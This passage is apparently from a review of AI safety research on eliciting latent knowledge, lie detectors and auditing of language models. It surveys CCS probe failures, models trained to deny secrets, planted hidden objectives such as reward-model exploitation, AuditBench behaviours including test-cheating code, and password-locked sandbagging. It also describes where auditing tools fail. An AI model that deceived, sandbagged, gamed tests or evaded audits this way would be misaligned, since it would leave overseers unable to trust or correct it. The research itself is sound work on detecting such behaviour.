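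Checking every region won't work for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and roughly matched sampling. In the 432-parameter network, they found neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number with one item left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's 16 neurons have denser connections that the researchers couldn't explain, and they had no estimate of its accuracy competitive with sampling. The center would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough.

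A method that works on the 10-parameter network can thus become useless at 432 parameters, which is still far smaller than a frontier model. The center argues that language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand these networks. This argument is a serious challenge to methods meant to explain a network completely, but it matters much less for a probe, which is used to read only one fact from a network.

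## Do methods for reading a model's knowledge find the known answer?

Researchers can train a probe on labelled examples to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, but they can only label statements they can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, proposed a way to train such a probe with almost no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns and colleagues thought that few features of a language model other than truth were likely to be consistent in this way.

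### Contrast-consistent search

CCS turns each yes/no question in a set into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, a probe could succeed just by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No".

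A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. Let p⁺ be its probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻ its probability that the "No" text is true. Training looks for the weights that minimise the total, over all questions, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises low confidence. With 0.5 for both texts, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with 1 and 0 it is zero.

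A probe that gets every answer backwards can also reach zero loss, so researchers need some labelled examples, but only to decide whether to flip the probe's answers.

### A probe that tracks a random word

Suppose we add either "Shed" or "Banana" at random to both texts for each question. One probe tracks the truth, and another tracks only the added word:

| Question | True answer | Added word | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Word probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
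|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Shed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are snakes mammals? | No | Shed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Banana | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Banana | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every row, although the word probe is right only half the time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the same construction works for any yes/no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0.

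Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe, we can replace *p* with 1 − *p* on whichever questions we like to produce any set of answers we want. This never changes the loss if the loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike.

These theorems refute the general claim that a low loss identifies knowledge. They don't show that training will find the wrong probe, or even that this probe can be linear. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS by adding the random words to film reviews and using the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS classified the original reviews as positive or negative with high accuracy, but adding the words reduced its accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

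Another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may only have detected whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word at the end of the text, which also wouldn't reveal the sentiment. A subtler version included examples in which Alice classified topics correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies and the right answer for most other topics.

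A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer and CCS failed to pick it out. CCS also tended to agree with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores logical consistency. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. They expect more sophisticated consistency conditions to have a similar problem, because a capable model will represent the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs are also consistent. A probe that found one person's beliefs would be much like the human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues.

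### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

Real data rarely contains anything as odd as a random "Banana". In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues instead fine-tuned eight language models to give some false answers, using each of 12 sets of true/false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition problems, for example, Bob's first digit is always one too high, so the model learns to label 24 + 31 = 65 as true when the prompt contains his name.

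The hardest test imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one that had learned the correct answers under Alice's name scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each kind of probe recovered.

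| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired texts | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on paired texts | 72% | – |
| Difference in means | 69% | – |
| Logistic regression | 68% | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% | – |
| CCS (no labels) | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on paired texts (no labels) | 54% | 36% |

Labels for easy questions carried over fairly well to hard questions that the model answered wrongly, where the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the probe recovered 89% of the gap.

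The last column shows that CCS did much worse when it had access to the hard questions, even though the attraction of a method without labels is that it can learn directly from them. CCS was also sensitive to wording. With one of the models, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format and none of it when the format varied. Logistic regression on paired texts fell only from 87% to 83%.

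The probes trained with labels usually tracked the truth in the model's middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. For Alice, that answer and the truth are the same, so her questions alone could not have distinguished the two kinds of probe. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer that works nearly as well as the best one, a rule they based partly on how the probes behaved with Bob.

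They also tried flagging Bob's answers as anomalies. Their detector learned what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Its average AUROC was as high as 0.95. It did worst on datasets where the models had not learned to answer very differently for Bob, which suggests it wasn't just reacting to Bob's name.

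### Features more prominent than the truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test data makes these methods look better than they are. This data often has no feature more prominent than the truth, equal numbers of true and false examples, and a definite answer to every question. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models, which had to judge each statement without reasoning first.

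Some methods used only prompts. The simplest was to ask the model directly. "Bootstrapped" prompting also showed the model some examples labelled with its own earlier guesses, and repeated this several times. The researchers trained the CCS and PCA probes on unlabelled examples of the hard task. They trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping that the same direction in the activations would work for harder questions. They also gave some probes and prompts the correct labels for the hard task, to see how much was possible with supervision.

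They had two ideas for doing better. One was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on correct labels for the easy one. The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes, each either random or a principal component, since at least one might track the truth. Some of these ensembles counted a probe positively if it agreed with the majority so far and negatively if it didn't. Others gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task got about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

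The first dataset consisted of school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In some prompts, a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how prominent the added feature is to the model.

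Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on statements by politicians and others, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly followed the political labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles still followed the political labels more closely than the accuracy labels. On comments from news sites, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting, including the PCA ensembles, tracked general toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

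*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), by Walter Laurito and colleagues, proposed a more direct remedy. It sorts the pairs of texts into clusters with similar activations and subtracts each cluster's average. If the professor's opinion separates the clusters, the subtraction should remove it. Canavan and colleagues tried this with CCS and PCA on the professor's opinions and found no appreciable gain over ordinary normalisation.

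### Unbalanced training sets

If someone wants to find the rare occasions when an AI breaks a rule, nearly all of the examples will be innocent. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a summary of the same work, explains why this imbalance should be a problem for CCS. CCS's normalisation step gives the "Yes" and "No" texts the same average, which makes it hard for a probe to learn that the answer is nearly always "no".

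A simplified calculation shows how much information could disappear. Suppose that one direction in the activations has the value +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and that a fraction *c* of the claims in the training set are correct. The "Yes" texts then average 2*c* − 1 in this direction, and subtracting that average leaves a variance of

4*c*(1 − *c*).

This variance is 1 when half of the claims are correct, about 0.04 when 99% are, and 0 when all or none are. When it is near 0, a method that looks for the direction with the most variation would find something else.

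Only half of this prediction held in the experiments. When all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, the CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with a balanced set. But when all the solutions were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as before, which surprised the researchers. This may be because the model finds some wrong solutions more plausible than others, so there is still variation along the direction.

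The more realistic dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands, written by an AI agent that was either doing a system administrator's task or secretly trying to download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, neither of the team's two remedies exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and only the easy-to-hard probe did. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, CCS had reached 0.75 with a balanced training set. According to Canavan and colleagues, methods without labels did badly on these commands even with balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as answer length.

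In this dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A method could use that difference to tell them apart without recognising malware, so even the better scores may be slightly too high.

### Questions without an answer

The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from within the maths:

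½Var(*G*) / (½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ<sub>G</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>)²)

*G* stands for the maths scores, *P* for the political scores, and μ for the average of each. Suppose the maths scores are +1 and −1 equally often. The result is then 100% if every political claim scores 0, and 50% if the political claims also score +1 and −1 equally often.

Every method that had no labels for the hard task scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, 60% means the standard deviation of the political scores is about 82% of that of the maths scores, so the method is almost as confident about political opinions as about maths.

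The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to separate maths from politics, and an ensemble of principal components that relied on the easy task was not very good at the maths. Bootstrapped prompting was good at the maths but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. But a supervised probe behaved well after training with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, so the activations contain enough information for the task.

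### Must a method pass these tests?

The random word "Banana" is close to a degenerate case because it is meaningless, easy to spot and easy to delete. But a feature that nobody has noticed could have the same effect, even if no careful researcher would deploy a probe on data like this. Political leaning is a more realistic example, because it was already in the dataset and the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

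Failing this kind of test is a serious problem for methods that use no labels. They are meant to find the truth where people can't check it, so people also can't check whether a method has found a different feature instead. Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failure. Excluding datasets with a prominent distraction doesn't solve the problem, because users wouldn't know which datasets those are. Users could rule out some distractions with labels from an easier task, and the malware detection results offer some hope for this, although only on the larger model.

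Unbalanced training sets are also realistic, but failing on them matters less if users can correct the imbalance. Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data using rough labels from a weak classifier, though they warn that this could run into the other two problems. Failures on unanswerable questions are the easiest of the three to dismiss. The researchers admit that mixing sums with political opinions is unrealistic, and that some methods failed because the two kinds of text were so different. A method that fails this test can still be useful if users can remove questions of opinion beforehand, but users can't easily remove questions that merely exceed the model's knowledge.

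The experiments also used fairly small models from 2024 and didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, so they are weak evidence about how such methods would do on a frontier model. They are better evidence against trusting the high scores that CCS and similar methods get on standard data.

### What counts as deception?

So far the known answer has been a fact about the world, such as the result of a sum. To test a lie detector, researchers also need to know whether the model was lying. Smith and colleagues compare the ways a model might mislead to deception in animals and people. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Smith and colleagues want a detector for the poker player's kind of deception and argue that most of the available examples might not be of that kind.

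One widely used test gives a model the role of a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, as an actor does, without trying to deceive anyone.

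In an early version of another test, a user says that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B chose a wrong answer, which the test would label as deceptive. But it often added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, and a model trying to fool the user would not say so.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

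Smith and colleagues considered easier targets. A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes. They could label an example as deceptive if the model's written reasoning mentions an intention to deceive, but then they couldn't tell whether a detector also works when the model doesn't write its intentions down. They could also train a false belief into a model, but they would have to check that the training worked. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tries eight earlier probes on models playing characters at odds with the facts, notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained on examples of lying. Smith and colleagues leave open whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on strategic deception, which they say nobody can currently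 test.

### Lies that researchers trained into a model

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build a test with better labels. They examined seven families of existing models trained to keep secrets and found little evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 new ones. For example, one type treats the user as a woman and another treats the user as a man, but both deny having any idea of the user's gender. In their private reasoning, these models write that they know the user's gender and should deny knowing it.

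The team kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French should choose the verb form for the right gender. On new questions of this kind, the models based on Qwen 3.5 behaved as intended 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 78% of the time.

The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing scores 0.5.

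| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Judging by its AUROC, the first probe could still rank lies above honest answers fairly often. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the team had used ordinary conversations to set the threshold for calling something a lie, and that threshold was in the wrong place. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 when the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model, which suggests that the training made the lies harder for it to detect. The other two detectors also did badly with the prompt, so at least part of their difficulty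 was with this type of secret.

A separate language model that read the private reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is more general. To prove that a model believes something it denies, researchers must have some way to detect the lie, so they can only build tests from lies that are already detectable.

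Four detectors were tested on 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, that had been told to lie. All four tended to do better on the more capable models, and bigger models were not harder to read. Nobody has shown whether this also holds for lies that come from training.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same types of secret and an eighth of their own. They trained probes on 152,980 conversations. In nearly all of these, the text itself or common knowledge showed whether the model was saying something false. Some of the probes read several layers and many words at once. In the test, the probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own hidden goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight types, and 0.81 and 0.83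 for the two gender secrets.

However, the probes had little or no advantage over asking the models directly. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, while their most elaborate probe had 0.908. When asked, these models apparently did little to hide their dishonesty, and a model that had learned to hide it might be harder to catch.

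The eighth type recommends renting computers from a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only to users on the enterprise plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those users, but 2% when the prompt described a free user, with whom the model behaves normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense believe its denials to free users.

The remaining type of model deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and the probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63. Cooney and colleagues had counted it among their most convincing models because it reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. But Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has this goal when someone just asks about it, so the probe may have been correct not to classify its denials as lies. They report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when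 the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. The low score could therefore mean either that the denials were wrongly labelled as lies or that the probe missed real ones. The only evidence about what the model believed comes from its reasoning, its behaviour and other attempts to read its activations, and any of these could be misleading.

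## Do auditing methods find behaviours that researchers planted?

A lie detector checks a particular statement, but someone who audits a model often doesn't know what to look for, and so has no labelled examples of the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews detectors for several kinds of hidden behaviour and concludes that each works only if its user already knows which behaviour to look for. Most also need labelled examples of it.

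To test an auditing method, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, check that it is there, and usually train the model not to admit to it. An auditor who doesn't know what they planted then investigates the model, within a limit on time or the amount of text, and submits one or more guesses. A tool helps if auditors succeed more often with it than without it.

For most behaviours, researchers can be more certain of the right answer when they plant the behaviour than when they test lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues had to show that their models believed the statements they denied, whereas researchers who plant a habit of flattery can count how often the model flatters people. A hidden goal is harder to verify because, as in reward learning, several goals can produce the same behaviour.

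### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit the errors of reward models. This goal explained all of the model's dozens of strange habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. An auditor had to find the goal to win the auditing game.

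*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained an open copy of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. They used invented documents and demonstrations of the habits, and also trained the model against disclosing its goal. Sheshadri and colleagues give an example of a background story that such documents can share, in which Oxford researchers discover that reward models across the industry give high scores to things that users don't like. Other laboratories confirm the finding, and people share AI-written recipes that inappropriately include chocolate. A model can learn from such documents what reward models supposedly score highly. The open copy picked up at least one habit that it wasn't directly trained on, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of separate habits.

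Three of the four human teams that played the original game found the objective. Anthropic reports that in its earlier experiments, some interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations, made it possible to win. The tools worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. A developer can trace behaviour this way in its own models, but outside auditors usually can't see the training data.

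### Agents in place of human teams

A result of three out of four is encouraging, but it comes from only four attempts on one model, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start from scratch as often as the researchers like.

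Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It found the planted goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the goal about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup>). If the researchers ran at least ten, a rate of 42% would mean that the agents tended to make the same mistakes or that the combining step sometimes discarded the right answer.

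Winning depended mainly on the interpretability tools and the search of the training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

Bricken and colleagues built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

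In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a new tool on the model from the 2025 game. The tool consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short text, the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The texts can contain false details, though their general theme is usually right. Agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and they could win without the training data. A commentary, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), puts their success rate at 12 to 15%, four to five times that of the comparison agents.

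Shenoy and colleagues tried to make the open copy describe its own behaviour. They used an introspection adapter, which is a small add-on to a model's weights. They had trained it on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours so that each would state its behaviour when asked. With the adapter attached, the open copy reported 16 of its 52 habits in answer to 100 general questions, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never mentioned reward models' scores as its goal, so an auditor would still have to work out what the habits had in common.

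### Models with a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted single facts instead. One kind of model, called Taboo, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, without revealing it. A third kind hides that it knows the user's gender, as some of Cooney and colleagues' models do.

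The auditor was a smaller language model than the one it investigated, to imitate a future in which people must audit systems more capable than any they trust. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and it had one guess for Taboo. Some of the tools only changed the prompt. With prefilling, for instance, the auditor chooses the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. Other tools showed the auditor words or concepts that the model's activations seemed to represent.

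The internal tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings when the model was answering ordinary questions. To check that the information came from the planted secret, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, which had not been trained on the secret. The results did not help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

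The researchers also asked the models directly about their secrets. Prefilling then revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, while the internal tools helped less. On the Taboo models, nearly every tool failed. (The internal tools had looked much better in an earlier draft, because narrow training had left traces of the secret word in the activations.)

This failure is less damaging than it looks, even though a single word is about the simplest secret a model can keep. A Taboo model can refuse a direct question without representing the word at all, in which case its activations contain nothing for an internal tool to find. Prefilling failed because training had strongly suppressed the English word itself. It worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, so asking in English had made a simple secret hard to extract.

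### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours, each in two ways and with two levels of training against confessing, which produced 56 models. The main set is based on Llama 3.3 70B. All the models play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company.

Some behaviours appear in most conversations. For example, one model always flatters the user and another promotes itself. Other behaviours appear only in certain contexts. These include favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers who work at Anthropic.

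To plant a behaviour by demonstration, the researchers trained a model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. The lighter version of this training used only example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stronger version also penalised confessions.

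According to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary, models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts if they had been trained on documents, and about 9% if they had been trained on demonstrations. These rates were measured before the stronger training, and afterwards they were about 2% and 1%. The researchers later found that faulty data had taught many of the strongly trained models to write the user's next message after finishing their own. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The figures below come from the revised paper.

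The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can set a system prompt and hold conversations with the model being audited, and in most versions of the experiment it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), it makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. Each tool is tested in 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

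Three of the tools make the model write something other than a normal answer. The agent can prefill the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue outside any conversation. Each of the three also has an assisted version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
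|---|---|
| Text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. Here, the vector is the difference between the activations for an honest response and a deceptive one.

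The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with planted documents and the lighter training against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on models with demonstrations and the stronger training. In this last group, which was the hardest, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with no tool, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

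The best tool, assisted text continuation, succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but its success rate depended on how the behaviour was planted. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained with documents. Since all four groups are the same size, it averaged only about 31% on the models trained with demonstrations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well write about that behaviour when it continues a document, so the tool is particularly suited to behaviours planted with documents.

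Interpretability tools helped mainly in the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

### Finding an opposition to AI regulation

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses only when someone discusses specific legislation. On the version from the easiest group, the plain agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16. This tool breaks a network's activations down into many features, each with a short label, and only a few are active at once. On general questions about the model, the active features included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

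The case shows how an internal tool can help an auditor find the right subject to ask about. It is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders are a good tool in general, because Sheshadri and colleagues picked it as an illustration from hundreds of combinations of tool and model, and had also used this model to tune their tools. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. Other tools did better even in this case. Activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) succeeded 14 times, and assisted prefilling and assisted text continuation succeeded 15 times each.

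### Why good evidence often did not help

Before running the agent, the researchers tested each tool on its own. They applied the tool to a model and gave the results to a judge, which knew the planted behaviour and decided whether each result pointed towards it. Tools that did well in this test often did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the "tool-to-agent gap" and describe several causes.

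In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue a text, it never did. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the advantage of the assisted versions, which produce many varied attempts from a single request.

In other runs, the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. About half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Agents without the summaries found one planted behaviour, withholding information when a user might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with them found it in only 37. The summaries did help agents find another behaviour, agreeing with users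 who are wrong, where successes rose from 17 to 41.

Agents sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion even when they had the right evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly excited as a conversation continues. The Petri summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for flattery. The judge's task was easier because it only had to recognise evidence for a known behaviour.

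Shenoy and colleagues gave the AuditBench agent their introspection adapter, which states a hypothesis in plain words and so might avoid these problems. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. In the revised AuditBench figures, the best earlier tool succeeded in 58.0% of runs, so it is unclear how much of this lead would remain. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their own behaviour at least once. The agent still failed in about four runs out of ten, so it was probably missing or rejecting some correct descriptions.

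### What a failed tool shows

Some AuditBench models are close to the simple cases that Christiano recommends. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary answers, and the plain agent reliably finds them by chatting with the model. The document-trained models with the lighter training are also relatively easy to audit. If a tool doesn't help with models like these, it may seem unlikely to help with a frontier model.

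In the inductive version of the argument, that conclusion depends on how often a *good* tool would fail the same test. Text continuation provides some evidence that a good tool can easily fail when the agent uses it badly. It was the best technique in the benchmark when a helper model wrote the prompts, but no better than having no tool when the agent operated it alone. Anyone who had seen only the second result would have discarded it. A failure of this kind is therefore weak evidence against the tool.

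The Petri summaries probably shouldn't be judged too harshly either. The concern for animals was no harder to see with them, but the agent stopped investigating on its own. The summaries also came from Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly offer opportunities for serious sabotage and were not designed to reveal most of the planted behaviours.

The case against steering towards honesty is stronger. This steering reduced success by 11 points even in the easiest group, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. A better agent might learn to discount false confessions, but it would need some other way to tell them from true ones. But the result counts against this particular vector, not against steering in general. Another vector, based on the openings that had drawn out confessions, was among the best of the internal tools.

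Later audits also suggest that testing a tool on one behaviour is not enough to judge it. *How to train your model organism* reports audits of 163 models with planted medical biases. The models give Asian patients lower doses, diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis more readily, or choose more aggressive treatment for young patients. Three internal tools, including steering towards honesty, helped auditors find the racial bias, but steering made them worse at finding the age bias. When auditors had no internal tools, their success correlated strongly with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79), so much of what these audits found was already visible in that reasoning.

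Several newer methods have not yet been fully compared with others. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The paper lists comparison with other methods as remaining work. *WaXup* (2026) found that introspection adapters quickly memorised the 520 models in their training set. It tries to improve on them and tests its own version on the smaller Qwen models in AuditBench.

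### Sandbaggers and decoys

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour to find, and the agent is not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. A real auditor may be examining a model with nothing wrong, and a false alarm could have serious consequences. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included harmless models in its game. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, which might make a dangerous model look safe.

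A red team trained five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Comparing scores with and without the password gave the known answer, because a model that scored at least ten percentage points higher with it must have been underperforming without it. The other models were decoys that had lost no ability but had odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were underperforming.

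| Stage | Time | What the blue team could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with simple models | 40 person-hours | Transcripts and prompts | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagger |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompts and deception probes | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Final, second phase | 80 person-hours | Training the models as well | 2 of 5 models correct |

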